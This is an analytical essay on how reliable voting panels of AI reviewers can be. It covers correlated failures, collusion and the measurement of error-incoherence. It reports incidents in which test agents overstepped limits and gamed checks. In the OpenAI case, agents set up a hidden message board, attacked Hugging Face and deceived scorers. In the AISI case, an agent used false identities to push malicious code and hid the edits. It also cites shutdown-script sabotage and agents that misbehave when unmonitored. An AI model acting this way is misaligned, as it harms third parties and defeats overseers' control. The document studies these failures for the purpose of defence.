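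The counting rules for traitors give no protection here, because all five votes are wrong even though there are no traitors. Lamport and colleagues discuss a similar limit. If a faulty radar sends bad data to several computers, their method can ensure that the computers all use the same data, but not that the data is correct. They recommend several separate radars as well as several computers. *Schneider on Security* advises designers to identify the threats before choosing defences, and raises the question of whether an attack that succeeds on one component would also succeed on others. The threat model for a panel of reviewers should therefore state how many could be wrong together on an input that somebody has chosen, as well as how many might be disloyal.

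Using different reviewers helps if they have different blind spots, because an attacker then has to find a change that misleads at least three of the five, and there may be no such change. But the average correlation between the reviewers' errors is a poor guide to whether one exists. Two panels could each fail on 1 pull request in 1,000, one because of scattered errors that nobody could reproduce, and the other because of a fixed blind spot that an attacker could exploit repeatedly. The firm should treat any repeatable failure of three reviewers as urgent, even if the failure has been seen only once.

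### What limits an adversary

In worst-case calculations, the adversary has all the control and information it needs. Real adversaries have less, and each limit on them reduces the harm they can do. Sealed votes, for example, limit the damage from a disloyal reviewer without anyone having to identify or remove it. Real adversaries' skill is also limited. Anderson and Needham cite surveys of banks and electricity meters in which the great majority of security failures came from people exploiting ordinary design and management blunders. Repairing systematic faults therefore also removes many openings an adversary would use. This is less reassuring when the adversaries are AI agents that are better than people at finding flaws.

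The firm can also limit what a disloyal agent can do. In the *Godzilla Strategies* thread, one commenter proposes an overseer whose only output is a single bit that shuts the other AI off. If the overseer fails to act, the firm is no worse off than without it, apart from the cost and the risk of false confidence. Wentworth replies that AI overseers' failures would be highly correlated, and that adding a safeguard helps only if it doesn't itself make failure more likely.

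If the firm gives each of its five reviewers a similar power, so that one rejection blocks a change, a harmful change has to mislead every loyal reviewer. With two disloyal reviewers and three loyal ones that err independently 10% of the time, one harmful change in 1,000 gets through, compared with 271 in 1,000 under majority voting. But even five loyal reviewers would wrongly block 41% of good changes, and one disloyal reviewer could block all of them. For changes to the password system, the firm might accept this and have an engineer look at what the panel blocks.

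A firm can also protect itself by using evidence that doesn't depend on anybody's word. If it runs a program on a set of inputs and compares the outputs with known right answers, the author's honesty doesn't affect the result. A vote among reviewers who have read the author's description of a change is worth much less when the author is dishonest. But the check has to cover the right thing. Anderson and Needham describe a prepaid electricity meter whose designers protected the amount of money on each token but not the price per unit. Fraudsters could make tokens that set the price at a fraction of a cent per unit, and the meter would then run almost forever.

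## Agents that misbehave together

Adding reviewers to outvote disloyal ones works only if the number of disloyal reviewers stays small, and the firm usually won't know that number. Suppose it thinks each reviewer has a 10% chance of being disloyal. A panel of five then has an average of 0.5 disloyal reviewers, whether or not the reviewers have anything in common, but the chance that three or more are disloyal and control every decision depends heavily on what they share.

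### One draw or five

Suppose each reviewer has a 10% chance of being disloyal. If five developers each trained one reviewer, and the reviewers' loyalties were independent, the chance of a disloyal majority would be 0.86%, by the same majority-vote formula used for errors. If the five reviewers are copies of one model, and its training settled whether it is loyal, they are either all loyal or all disloyal. The chance of a disloyal majority is then 10%, and it would be the same for a panel of 101 copies.

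Copies still protect against slips. Suppose, as before, that a disloyal reviewer always votes wrong and a loyal one errs independently 10% of the time. On average, a single reviewer would then get 190 of 1,000 decisions wrong, five copies would get 108 wrong, and five separately trained reviewers would get about 51 wrong. The average for the copies is misleading, because the firm has a 90% chance of about 9 wrong decisions and a 10% chance of getting all 1,000 wrong.

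Most panels fall somewhere between these extremes, and reliability engineers have a simple description of such cases, the beta-factor model. It splits each component's chance of failure, p, into a shared part βp, which strikes all the components at once, and a separate part (1 − β)p, which strikes each one independently. The chance of a disloyal majority is then

βp + (1 − βp) × M,

where M is the majority-vote formula with (1 − β)p as each reviewer's chance of disloyalty. If p is 10% and a fifth of the risk is shared, the shared part is 2%, the separate part is 8% and M is 0.45%. The total is about 2.4%, and more than four-fifths of it comes from the shared part.

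| Number of reviewers | Nothing shared | A fifth of the risk shared | Copies of one model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.8% | 3.8% | 10% |
| 5 | 0.86% | 2.4% | 10% |
| 7 | 0.27% | 2.1% | 10% |
| 11 | 0.03% | 2.0% | 10% |

If a fifth of the risk is shared (β = 0.2), the chance of a disloyal majority can't fall below 2%, however many reviewers are on the panel. Reducing the shared fraction therefore helps more than adding reviewers. If the firm halved β to a tenth, a panel of five would have a 1.6% chance of a disloyal majority.

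Making every reviewer more trustworthy also helps, but shared risk then makes up even more of the risk that remains. Suppose better training cuts p, the chance that a given reviewer is disloyal, from 10% to 0.1%. If loyalties were independent, the chance of a disloyal majority among five reviewers would be about 1 in 100 million. With a fifth of the risk shared, it is about 1 in 5,000.

How the firm should respond when an audit catches a disloyal reviewer also depends on what the reviewers share. If they share nothing, the chance that disloyal reviewers hold a majority rises to about 5%, so replacing the one who was caught is probably enough. If they share a fifth of the risk, the chance is 23%. If they are copies, the other four are disloyal too, and replacing one with another copy would not help.

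Engineers can estimate β for pumps and valves from records of past failures. The firm has no such record for the loyalty of AI models, so its β is largely a guess. Measured correlations between models' honest errors aren't enough to determine β, because two models could share misconceptions without sharing loyalties, or the reverse.

### Four routes to joint misbehaviour

The beta-factor model doesn't say where the shared part comes from. For AI agents, there are at least four possible routes:

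| Route | Do the agents need to communicate? | Do they need an aim? |
|---|---|---|
| A common disposition | No | No, though the disposition may be an aim |
| A common trigger in the environment | No | No |
| Spread through messages | Yes | No |
| Deliberate collusion | Not always | Yes |

Training might give all five reviewers a common disposition, such as a habit of approving whatever gets a task finished. A common trigger acts on agents that otherwise behave well. For example, a required test that no program could pass might lead every reviewer that meets it to look for a way round the rules. Misbehaviour spreads through messages if one reviewer writes in the shared notes that a security rule no longer applies and the others believe it. In deliberate collusion, several reviewers back each other's wrong votes to get a backdoor approved.

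These routes need different remedies. Sealing the votes stops messages but does not address a shared disposition or trigger. Buying reviewers from different developers helps with a shared disposition, but perhaps not with a trigger strong enough to affect any model. Several routes can operate at once, as they seem to have done in the largest known case.

### Twelve hundred agents meant to be alone

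In July 2026, OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of how well AI agents can attack software. Each agent has to break into a target program through one specified flaw and retrieve a piece of data, the flag, as proof. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep them isolated from one another. The main outside account of what followed is Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). The three spent six days at OpenAI for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems for dangerous abilities.

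All the agents installed software from one shared store, and some discovered that they could leave messages there by creating folders with chosen names. Between 8 and 13 July, about 1,200 agents used this message board to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, mostly to try to learn how ExploitGym scored its tasks.

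The agents didn't act independently. Those 700 were at most a few per cent of all the agents OpenAI had launched, but of the 533 that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90% joined in. It is less clear which route led them to act together.

There is good evidence that the agents shared a disposition. About 95% of those involved ran on a single research model, and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the company had trained the research model to persist and to collaborate with other agents, and training had sometimes rewarded improvised channels of communication. Agents had also used an earlier board, which OpenAI erased without recognising its significance when it replaced the software store on 6 July. Two days later, agents set up two new boards about five hours apart. The agent behind the second didn't know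 about the first, so messages can't explain why both had the same idea.

They also shared a trigger. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any model, and many of these were probably impossible. According to OpenAI, these 198 tasks, 22% of the total, made up 93% of those discussed on the board, so an unsolved task was nearly 50 times as likely to be discussed there as any other.

Agents used messages to organise the attack, and the messages gave at least some of them a reason to join. One agent sent about a tenth of all the assignments on the board while it was active, and 9 of 30 randomly chosen agents had received work that originated with it. Wijk and colleagues also had AI systems classify why 100 agents joined the attack in its busiest hour, allowing more than one reason per agent. Ninety-seven wanted information about the scoring or access to it, 25 were following an assignment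 or a division of labour, and 21 wanted to help other agents. One agent's reasoning cited both the trigger, an impossible task, and the example of other agents: "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

By then the agents were deliberately colluding to deceive the scoring system. Most of the deception targeted automated checks, and Wijk and colleagues found only rare, weak signs of agents trying to hide from people.

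The agents also shared a mistaken belief. They had worked out how to calculate the flags, but thought a scorer would read their records and reject any flag they hadn't obtained through the specified flaw. OpenAI had never set up such a check. Hundreds of agents spent days trying to deceive the scorer they imagined, and their discussions evidently didn't correct the error.

The investigators found that one of the 1,200 agents refused to take part and between three and six considered alerting people, but they found none that tried. If each agent had independently had even a 1 in 400 chance of alerting someone, there would have been a 95% chance of at least one alert. The lack of alerts therefore suggests that nearly all the agents were very unlikely to report the misbehaviour. This may be partly because they had no obvious way to report it, which one agent gave as a reason.

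### What the incident can't settle

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the agents as operating under reduced safeguards. The filters that usually block dangerous hacking work were off because the test was meant to measure what the models could do without them. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI found that its production software and instructions could cut the tendency to break into infrastructure to less than 1% of its previous level. The incident is therefore a poor guide to how often customers' agents would misbehave, but a better one to how closely one agent's misbehaviour can depend on another's.

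Even there, the 90% figure is hard to interpret, because agents that found the board weren't typical. William Anderson, in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (2026), points out that an agent was unlikely to find it unless it was already looking for ways to cheat. Such agents may have been ready to join an attack before they read the messages, which may only have given them a justification. To measure the effect of the messages themselves, researchers would have to show the board to a random selection of agents and hide it from the rest.

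The investigation also had an independence problem. The records were far too long for people to read, so the investigators relied heavily on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. These agents often adopted the point of view of the agent whose record they were analysing. In one case, their analysis didn't make clear that an act was malicious and deceptive. Wijk and colleagues checked what they could by hand, but say they couldn't rule out deception by the agents assisting them.

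### Turning together without a lasting goal

Many warnings about AI concern an agent that pursues a hidden harmful goal in every setting. Anderson, of the Cooperative AI Foundation, takes the July incident as evidence that agents without such a goal can also be dangerous. A particular context can make an agent act against its developers' intentions, for example when it is trying hard to score well on an impossible task, and other copies in the same context are likely to do the same. The cause may be a message from another agent or something in a shared environment, such as a website or a company's code.

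Testing one agent at a time would miss this correlation. Suppose each of the five reviewers deliberately votes wrong on 2% of pull requests and has no lasting goal. If they do so independently, at least three will vote wrong on the same pull request about 8 times in 100,000. If a feature of the pull request triggers all five at once, this will happen 2,000 times in 100,000. The firm would measure the same 2% rate in both cases if it tested each reviewer alone.

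Anderson concludes that a developer can't show a group is safe just by showing that its models have no consistent hidden goal. He also concludes that an AI monitor should be a different model from the ones it watches, ideally from a different family. He considers correlated failures of this kind less dangerous than a coordinated plot by agents waiting for a signal, and says it is still unclear how strong the spread between agents is.

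### How readily misbehaviour spreads

Researchers have begun to measure that spread in experiments. *Mind Viruses* (2026) tested four ideas, two harmless and two harmful, by giving one agent an idea in its instructions and letting it message others. The harmless ideas spread in all the models tested, but the harmful ones spread only in some. In one run, a group of agents started a project to protect whales from noise. The ideas often failed to spread beyond the agents that the first agent had contacted.

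The second step determines whether an idea dies out. Let R be the average number of agents that each converted agent goes on to convert. If R is below 1, one source converts R/(1 − R) others on average, which is one agent when R is 0.5 and nine when R is 0.9. If R is above 1, the idea can spread through the whole group. R depends on how easily agents are persuaded and how many of them read each message. If a message has a 1% chance of converting each reader, it converts an average of 0.04 agents when four other reviewers read it and 12 when 1,200 agents do.

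Papadopoulos and colleagues (2026) studied how harmful ideas spread between agents and, according to Anderson, found the risks currently easy to mitigate. He notes that realistic spread may be hard to simulate, since the ideas researchers choose may not be the ones that would arise and spread in a real group. An idea planted in an agent's instructions is also quite different from one that hundreds of agents have reason to welcome because they are all stuck on impossible tasks.

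*Mitigating Misalignment Contagion by Steering with Implicit Traits* (2026) had models play repeated games in which each player can gain at the others' expense, and assessed their traits before and after. Models with ordinary instructions drifted towards antisocial behaviour. Repeating the instructions, a seemingly obvious remedy, often made the drift worse, while reinforcing traits the model already had reduced it.

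Ideas can also pass between agents that never run at the same time. *Interactive Alignment* (2026) points out that in the July incident, texts left on the board carried goals and information from one evaluation to another, although the reports don't suggest that any agent made a full copy of itself. A notes file that the firm's reviewers keep from week to week is therefore a channel of communication, even if every vote is sealed. Agents can also use such channels to restrain each other. In July, one agent asked on the board whether it should email a dataset's owner from a system the agents had hacked. Another objected that this would be manipulation, and the first agent dropped the plan.

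### Drexler's case that collusion is avoidable

Eric Drexler argues in *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* that AI systems will not always collude, even if they are far more capable than people. If they did, there would be no point in having untrusted systems check each other. He would divide a large task among systems with narrow jobs. Some would compete to propose plans and others to find faults in them. People would choose between the plans, specialised agents would carry them out, and other agents would monitor the work. His argument, adapted from his earlier report *Reframing Superintelligence*, rests on six conditions that make collusion easier or harder. The last column of the table applies them to the July incident.

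| | Collusion is easier if | Collusion is harder if | Agents on the July board |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of agents | few | many | about 1,200 |
| Agents that refuse | can't stop it | can stop it | couldn't stop it |
| Similarity | alike | diverse | about 95% from one model |
| Communication | free | restricted | free, against OpenAI's intention |
| Decisions | repeated and visible | single and hard to observe | several days of visible messages |
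| Knowledge of all this | shared | not shared | largely shared |

The number of agents was the only condition that should have made collusion harder. The incident therefore doesn't refute Drexler, whose design would have reversed most of the other conditions. But it shows how the conditions depend on each other. A large number of agents hinders collusion only if all of them have to join, and the July attack got stronger with each agent that joined. OpenAI's design also restricted communication, but the agents got round the restrictions.

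The second condition interacts with the third in the same way, because letting a single reviewer block a change helps much less when reviewers tend to be disloyal together. Under this rule, forcing a bad change through takes five disloyal reviewers instead of three. If the reviewers' loyalties are independent, the chance of having enough disloyal reviewers falls from 0.86% to 1 in 100,000. If a fifth of the risk is shared, it falls only from 2.4% to 2.0%, and if the reviewers are copies of one another, it stays at 10%.

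One objection to Drexler is that agents may be able to coordinate without communicating. The economist Thomas Schelling observed that people who can't talk to each other often manage to meet by choosing the place that stands out most. Disloyal reviewers could do the same if each decided to approve, say, the first payment change of the month. Copies of one model could do this especially well, because each can predict the others' choices by considering what it would choose itself. Wijk and colleagues noticed something similar in July, when agents often seemed to understand messages with too little context to make sense alone. They suggest that running on the same or similar models may have given the agents that context.

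The objection's strength depends on how confident a disloyal reviewer can be that its colleagues will join in. Suppose it votes wrong on a pull request where loyal reviewers would make no mistake, so it needs at least two of the other four to do the same for a majority. If each has a 10% chance of joining in, the plan works 5% of the time. At 50% it works 69% of the time, and at 90% it almost always works. Sealed votes don't prevent this kind of collusion, but diversity makes it much riskier, because a reviewer that guesses wrong casts a lone bad vote that the firm can investigate. Drexler's case is therefore strong against collusion among agents that really differ and know little about each other, but weaker when agents share a disposition or trigger, because then none of them has to guess what the others will do.

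*AI Safety Without Trusting AI* also argues that developers will want these conditions because competing proposals and varied critics give better answers. But some practical pressures work against these conditions. OpenAI trains its leading models to communicate and divide up work because this makes them faster, and it believes the agents' improvised collaboration came from that training. A firm may also find it simpler to run five copies of the model it already uses than to buy and test five different ones.

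## Which kind of failure today's AI agents show

When the firm finds a wrong vote in its records, the right response depends on the kind of failure. Extra votes help against random failures, systematic failures need a repair, and a disloyal reviewer may have to be removed. The record contains only the wrong vote, so the firm has to infer the kind of failure from other evidence. *The Hot Mess of AI* is the most ambitious attempt to do this for real models. In it, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) measured how much a model's errors vary when it repeats a task. They wanted to find out whether models fail by consistently pursuing a wrong goal or by being a "hot mess", with actions that don't serve any goal.

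### Bias, variance and error-incoherence

Suppose one model does the same task many times, and each result has a numerical score. The average squared distance between the results and the right answer splits into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

The bias is the distance between the model's average result and the right answer. The variance is the average squared distance between the individual results and that average. Hägele and colleagues define error-incoherence as the variance divided by the error. It is 0 if the model makes the same error in every run, and it approaches 1 if the results scatter around the right answer. For a set of tasks, they divide the total variance by the total error.

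Statisticians normally use this formula to compare models trained on different data. Hägele and colleagues apply it to repeated runs of one finished model, so a misconception that affects every run counts as bias, even if the model picked it up by accident.

The formula is simpler for yes/no verdicts, where a wrong verdict scores 1 and a right one scores 0. If t is the model's chance of being wrong on a case, its average score is t, so bias² is t² and the variance is t(1 − t), which add up to t. Dividing the variance by this total gives an error-incoherence of 1 − t for a single case. Over many cases, error-incoherence is the chance that a second run gets a case right when the first run got it wrong.

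Suppose the firm's five reviewers are copies of one model with a 10% error rate. Error-incoherence is 90% if all pull requests are equally hard, and 0% if the copies always fail on the same 100. It is 62% in the more realistic panel, where t is 0.6 on 100 hard pull requests and about 0.044 on the other 900.

A vote of five removes only 31% of the errors, not 62%, because most runs are wrong on the hard pull requests, even though 40% of the error there is variance. Error-incoherence measures how often a model repeats its errors, but the outcome of a vote depends on how many cases have t above one half.

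### Longer reasoning and larger models

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family of open models. The tasks included difficult science questions (GPQA), general-knowledge questions (MMLU), repairs to real software (SWE-bench), and safety questions on topics such as self-preservation. They collected at least 30 samples per question. For multiple-choice questions, their main error measure penalises confident wrong answers more heavily than squared error does, but they report similar patterns with squared error.

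Hägele and colleagues' most consistent finding is that error-incoherence rises as a model reasons for longer or takes more actions. Difficulty could be part of the explanation, since models reason longer about harder questions. To check this, they split the runs on each question or task into a shorter and a longer half. The longer half had substantially higher error-incoherence but similar accuracy.

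This doesn't prove that long reasoning causes inconsistent errors, because a run may become long when the model is already confused. When the researchers gave models a larger reasoning budget, error-incoherence fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4, which suggests that length alone is not the cause.

The effect of model size was mixed. Larger Qwen3 models had lower error-incoherence on easy MMLU questions, but on the hardest questions it stayed level or rose with size, and the rise was noisy. Gemma 3 showed a similar rise on the hardest questions, while Llama 3 did not. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained small models to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the minimum of a mathematical function. As model size increased, bias fell faster than variance, so variance made up more of the remaining error.

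A model can make far fewer errors than its predecessor and still have higher error-incoherence. Suppose an older model always fails on 20 of 100 questions, fails half the time on another 20, and gets the rest right. It makes 30 errors on average, and its error-incoherence is 17%. A newer model fails half the time on 10 questions and gets the rest right. It makes 5 errors on average, but its error-incoherence is 50%.

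Hägele and colleagues also tested how well averaging repeated answers removes variance. They collected 320 answers from o4-mini to each GPQA question, each giving a probability for every option, and averaged them in groups of up to 32. The variance fell in proportion to the group size, while the bias stayed the same. The average of 32 answers would have about 3% of the variance of a single answer. If half of a model's error is variance, averaging 32 answers would remove about 48% of the error, and almost all of the rest would be bias.

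Theory predicts this if the runs on each question are independent. The method is harder to apply to agents that act in the world, because they usually can't undo 31 attempts and keep only the average.

### Evidence from newer models

These models were at the frontier in the summer of 2025, and newer ones have long since replaced them. Nobody seems to have published the same decomposition for the models of 2026. *An Investigation of Model Coherence* (Graham, Barsheshat et al., 2026) is the closest substitute. In that study, models answered 175 questions 20 times each. Another model, Claude Opus 4.8, then grouped the answers into positions that a single agent could not sincerely hold at the same time.

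The frontier models from OpenAI and Anthropic rarely gave contradictory answers to the same question. Their answers averaged 1.06 effective positions per question, where 1 means that all 20 answers were compatible. Depending on the model, all 20 were compatible on 71% to 94% of the questions.

Graham and colleagues chose short, clear questions with high stakes or obvious answers because a model can vary its answers without being confused, for example when a question is ambiguous or the model has no preference between two options. These causes may explain some of the variation in other studies. But Graham and colleagues tested statements, not long series of actions, and a model can be consistently wrong. Their result therefore can't show whether a 2026 agent's errors on a hard task are mostly bias or mostly variance.

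Graham and colleagues also reanalysed the data from *The Hot Mess of AI* and report that most conventional measures of consistency show the opposite trend. Both results could be right. In the example of the older and newer models, the newer one has higher error-incoherence but answers 90 questions consistently, compared with 80 for the older one.

Agents that carry out longer tasks still vary between runs. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) found that an agent operating ordinary software may complete a task once and fail on a repeat attempt. Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models on two sets of agent tasks and found that reliability, a score combining consistency, robustness and predictability, had improved only slightly over 24 months of new models. Random-looking failure is therefore still common, although these results don't show what causes any particular failure.

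Some evidence about misaligned models may exaggerate how random they are. Researchers often study misalignment by training a model on a narrow bad habit, such as writing insecure code. When Graham and colleagues asked one such model 20 times who it was, it gave five incompatible identities, while the original model always gave the same one. If this training makes models inconsistent, experiments with them could be a poor guide to an agent that acquired a stable aim in some other way.

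### Does inconsistency count against a hidden aim?

Hägele and colleagues take their results as evidence that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a goal nobody trained the AI to have. Their blog post gives the example of an AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry. They still worry about goals that developers train into an AI by mistake, and think researchers should give these relatively more attention.

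The LessWrong post *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* objects that this conclusion relies on two meanings of "incoherence". In ordinary English, an incoherent agent can't pursue a goal effectively, but a very capable agent could have high error-incoherence if its few errors varied. In the post's example, a model has a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001, so nearly all of its error is variance, but this doesn't tell us whether it would pursue goals contrary to ours. The post also argues that the results on model size tend to support the opposite conclusion, and that the paper rules out by assumption deceptive agents that plan to act against their developers.

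Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, who helped write the paper and proposed the hot mess theory in 2023, defended it in the comments. He accepted that parts of the blog post were sloppy and revised it to clarify that the measure concerns only the share of error due to variance. But he maintained that a model with much more variance than bias is safer, since any goal it pursued against its training would differ between runs and over time. He also denied that the paper leaves out deceptive agents, arguing that such an agent would consistently bring about an outcome people don't want, so its failures would count as bias.

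His first point is a good one for organisations. If five reviewers pursue different bad goals from one run to the next, they will rarely spoil the same decision, and a vote can overrule them. The point is weaker for an agent that acts alone, because a single run may do serious harm.

His second point holds only if the deceptive agent misbehaves in most test runs. If it never misbehaves during testing, researchers find neither bias nor variance. If it misbehaves occasionally, almost all of the measured error is variance.

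### A deliberate act in 5% of runs

An agent might deliberately commit a harmful act in 5% of its runs on a task. If the act scores 1 and its absence scores 0, the average score is 0.05, so bias² is 0.0025 and the variance is 0.05 × 0.95, or 0.0475. The total error is 0.05, and 95% of it is variance. This share, the error-incoherence, would be 99% if the agent committed the act in 1% of runs.

An agent that made an unintentional mistake in 5% of runs would get the same score. On a single yes/no case, error-incoherence depends only on how often the error occurs, so it can't be used to tell why the error occurs.

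If nobody reacts to what an agent does, one might reasonably expect a capable agent with a harmful aim to behave more consistently. When one act serves its aim best, it has no obvious reason to choose that act in one run and not in the next. But an agent that faces audits may do better by misbehaving rarely and unpredictably, much as a poker player gains by bluffing only some of the time.

The apparent randomness may also come from the agent's surroundings. Suppose the agent commits the harmful act whenever its logs show that monitoring is off, which happens in 5% of runs. Anyone who read the logs could predict every harmful act, but researchers who ignored them would still calculate 95% error-incoherence.

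The multiple-choice experiments in *The Hot Mess of AI* have a similar limitation. The researchers tested each question with ten different sets of worked examples in the prompt, running the model three times with each set. A model that always failed with one set and never with the other nine would have 90% error-incoherence under squared error, although chance played no part in its answers. The researchers deliberately included variation from the prompt, but some of the variance they measured may therefore come from repeatable responses to different prompts.

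An agent can behave differently from run to run and still pursue a clear aim within one run. Evidence of an aim has to come from what the agent did after it started to misbehave. If slips are rare, ten unrelated ones are unlikely to occur in the same run, but a single decision may lead an agent to take ten steps towards one end.

### Nineteen actions in ten runs

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI systems, observed such a sequence in July 2026. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs in which seven models tried to break into simulated computer networks. The agents had internet access, and AISI had switched off the filters that normally block dangerous hacking. In 10 of the runs, AISI found a total of 19 actions that went outside the scope of the test and targeted real people or organisations.

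| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

AISI says the 19 actions clustered into a few connected behaviours, and that most came from one sustained effort by a Mythos 5 agent to insert malicious code into a public software project. The agent researched the project's maintainers, created several false identities and used them to press a maintainer to approve the code. When someone publicly challenged the change, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered continuing under a new identity. The maintainer refused to approve the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

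The failure in that run fits the definition of adversarial failure, because the agent had an aim and adapted its actions to the human review that stood in its way. Its aim was to complete the task AISI had set, so the run isn't evidence of a lasting wish to do harm. AISI also says it can't be sure when the agent understood that its actions were affecting the real world.

Across runs, the same behaviour looks partly random, since it was absent from 34 of Mythos 5's 43 runs. If those runs had been exact repeats of one task, error-incoherence would have been about 79%. But AISI used two simulated networks, and in some runs a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that it couldn't solve the task within the rules. The faulty prompt may have encouraged the misbehaviour but can't fully explain it, because agents also misbehaved in some runs where they had the instructions they needed.

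Comparing the models suggests a systematic cause, either in Mythos 5 itself or in how it responded to these tests. If all the runs had been independent and equally likely to go wrong, Mythos 5 would have had nine or more of the ten bad runs in only about one in 3,000 experiments. But the runs were not fully independent, so the evidence for a difference between models is weaker than this calculation implies. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate, along with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used what it had left.

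The same failure can be adversarial at the level of a single run, random across repeated runs of one case, and systematic for a model under certain conditions. A claim that today's agents mostly fail in one of these ways is therefore incomplete if the level is left out. A similar mixture appeared in the attack on Hugging Face, where agents with common training worked together towards a shared end. The level that matters most to the firm is the one that determines which reviewers fail together on the same pull request.

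### Observations that separate the kinds

The firm can learn more by changing one thing at a time. It can repeat the run, vary the case, or vary the stakes and checks. The table lists the results each kind of failure would usually produce.

| Change | Random failure | Systematic failure | Adversarial failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat the same run | The error usually disappears | The error usually returns | The error may do either |
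| Vary the case or the model | Errors show no pattern | Errors follow a shared feature | Errors follow opportunities to serve the aim |
| Vary the stakes or checks | The error rate stays about the same | The error rate stays about the same | Errors may move to where they pay or where checks are weak |

A few repeats are enough to distinguish an error that occurs in every run from one that occurs in a tenth of them. Detecting a rare act takes many more. To have a 95% chance of seeing an act at least once, the firm needs 59 runs if the act occurs in 5% of runs, and 299 if it occurs in 1%.

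To find a shared cause, the firm should also test the reviewers on variations of the case. If five reviewers approved a harmful change with a misleading description, the firm can show them the same change with an accurate description, and other harmful changes with misleading descriptions. If they err mainly when the description is misleading, the cause is probably systematic. The firm can give the same cases to other models to see how widely they share the fault. *Latent Coherence* (2026) found that persistent inconsistencies in seven models' probability estimates were mostly specific to the question and had no common direction across models. Other models may therefore be able to outvote an error that one model repeats every time.

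Varying the instructions can also show that apparent evidence of an aim is misleading. Graham and colleagues recount that Schlatter and colleagues found models sabotaging a shutdown script to finish their work, which looked like self-preservation. Rajamanoharan and Nanda later found that the resistance largely disappeared when the prompt made clear that shutdown took priority over the task. The models had apparently been interpreting an unclear instruction in different ways.

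Researchers can recreate a serious incident, change one condition, such as whether the task has a solution, and see whether the misbehaviour stops. *OpenAI-HuggingFace* (2026) reproduced the behaviours behind the July attack in purpose-built test environments, then developed an automated method that could elicit them from general descriptions. According to the paper, current alignment tests don't check for most of these behaviours.

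A firm can get the most direct evidence of an adversarial failure by changing the checks on an agent. Suppose the firm runs a coding agent 400 times on the same kind of task. In 200 runs, the agent learns that an engineer will inspect its work, and in the other 200 it learns that nobody will. If it plants a flaw in 2 of the inspected runs and 18 of the others, chance alone would produce a split this uneven in fewer than 1 in 2,000 such experiments. The firm can also block the method an agent used and see whether it tries to find another way to the same goal, as the agent in AISI's tests did.

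An honest agent might take more care when it expects an inspection, so an uneven split doesn't prove a harmful aim. Evaluators can test for this by including tasks where the agent could make ordinary mistakes but would gain nothing from sabotage. If announcing an inspection reduces mistakes on those tasks as much as it reduces failures on the others, extra care is the likelier explanation. In a smaller experiment, Graham and colleagues asked 20 short factual questions under different framings, including promises of reward and threats of punishment, and the frontier models' answers stayed highly consistent. So stakes don't change every kind of answer, but factual questions give a model little reason to deceive.

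An even split is weaker evidence, because an agent that recognises the experiment can behave the same way in both halves. The firm can make the experiment harder to recognise by running it on real pull requests and choosing at random which ones to announce as inspected. The firm should still inspect every pull request before merging it.

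## The argument for building a reliable group from usually safe agents

Most of Mythos 5's runs in AISI's tests contained no unsanctioned action. If an agent turns hostile in only some runs, the other runs might be able to outvote the hostile ones. The AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano made perhaps the clearest argument for this in October 2016, in a proposal he called reliability amplification. He assumes that an agent that fails will do the worst thing it can, and still thinks a group can be safer than its members.

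### Why combining agents multiplies failure

Christiano wanted to build a strong AI system out of many weaker agents, a process he calls capability amplification. Suppose each weak agent makes a bad decision 1% of the time, the strong system combines ten of their decisions, and one bad decision spoils the result. The strong system then fails about 9.6% of the time (1 − 0.99¹⁰). Combining ten of these systems in the same way raises the failure rate to about 63%, and one more round takes it above 99.9%. His training plan repeats the process many times, so it needs a separate step that makes the agents more reliable again.

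His definition of a usually safe agent uses its policy, the rule that determines what the agent does in every situation. A benign policy is safe on every input. An agent is ε-close to benign if the distribution its policy comes from is within ε of a benign distribution in total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. For example, the agent might have an aligned policy, which serves the people it works for, with probability 1 − ε, and an adversarial policy, which does whatever harm it can, with probability ε.

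An agent with ε at 1% is quite different from a careless agent that gets 1% of its judgements wrong. When the draw makes the first agent unsafe, it may lie, argue for a harmful plan or wait for a better opportunity to cause harm.

### Three agents and an approval vote

Christiano's remedy is to draw three agents, let them talk for a while and have each propose an action. Each agent then approves any number of the three proposals, and the group carries out the one with the most approvals, breaking ties at random.

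With ε at 1%, all three agents are aligned 97.03% of the time, exactly one is hostile 2.94% of the time, and two or three are hostile 0.03% of the time. Christiano treats a hostile majority as a lost cause, so the gain has to come from the cases with one hostile agent. If the group picked a proposal at random, it would fail in a third of those cases, and its overall failure rate would be 1%, the same as for a single agent. If the two aligned agents always recognise and back each other's proposals, only the hostile majorities remain, and the rate is

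3ε² − 2ε³,

or about 0.03%. This is the three-reviewer formula from before, with hostility in place of error. The rate is of order ε², so halving ε makes the group about four times safer.

Aligned agents won't always manage this. Let q be the chance that a lone hostile agent gets its proposal through. The group's failure rate is then

3ε(1 − ε)²q + 3ε² − 2ε³,

which is close to 3qε when ε is small and q isn't. The group beats a single agent only if q is below about one third. If q is 10%, the failure rate falls from 1% to 0.32%, and a further vote among three such groups reduces it to about 0.10%, provided that groups recognise bad proposals as well as individuals do. Christiano expected a reduction by a constant factor like this to be more likely than the full reduction to ε².

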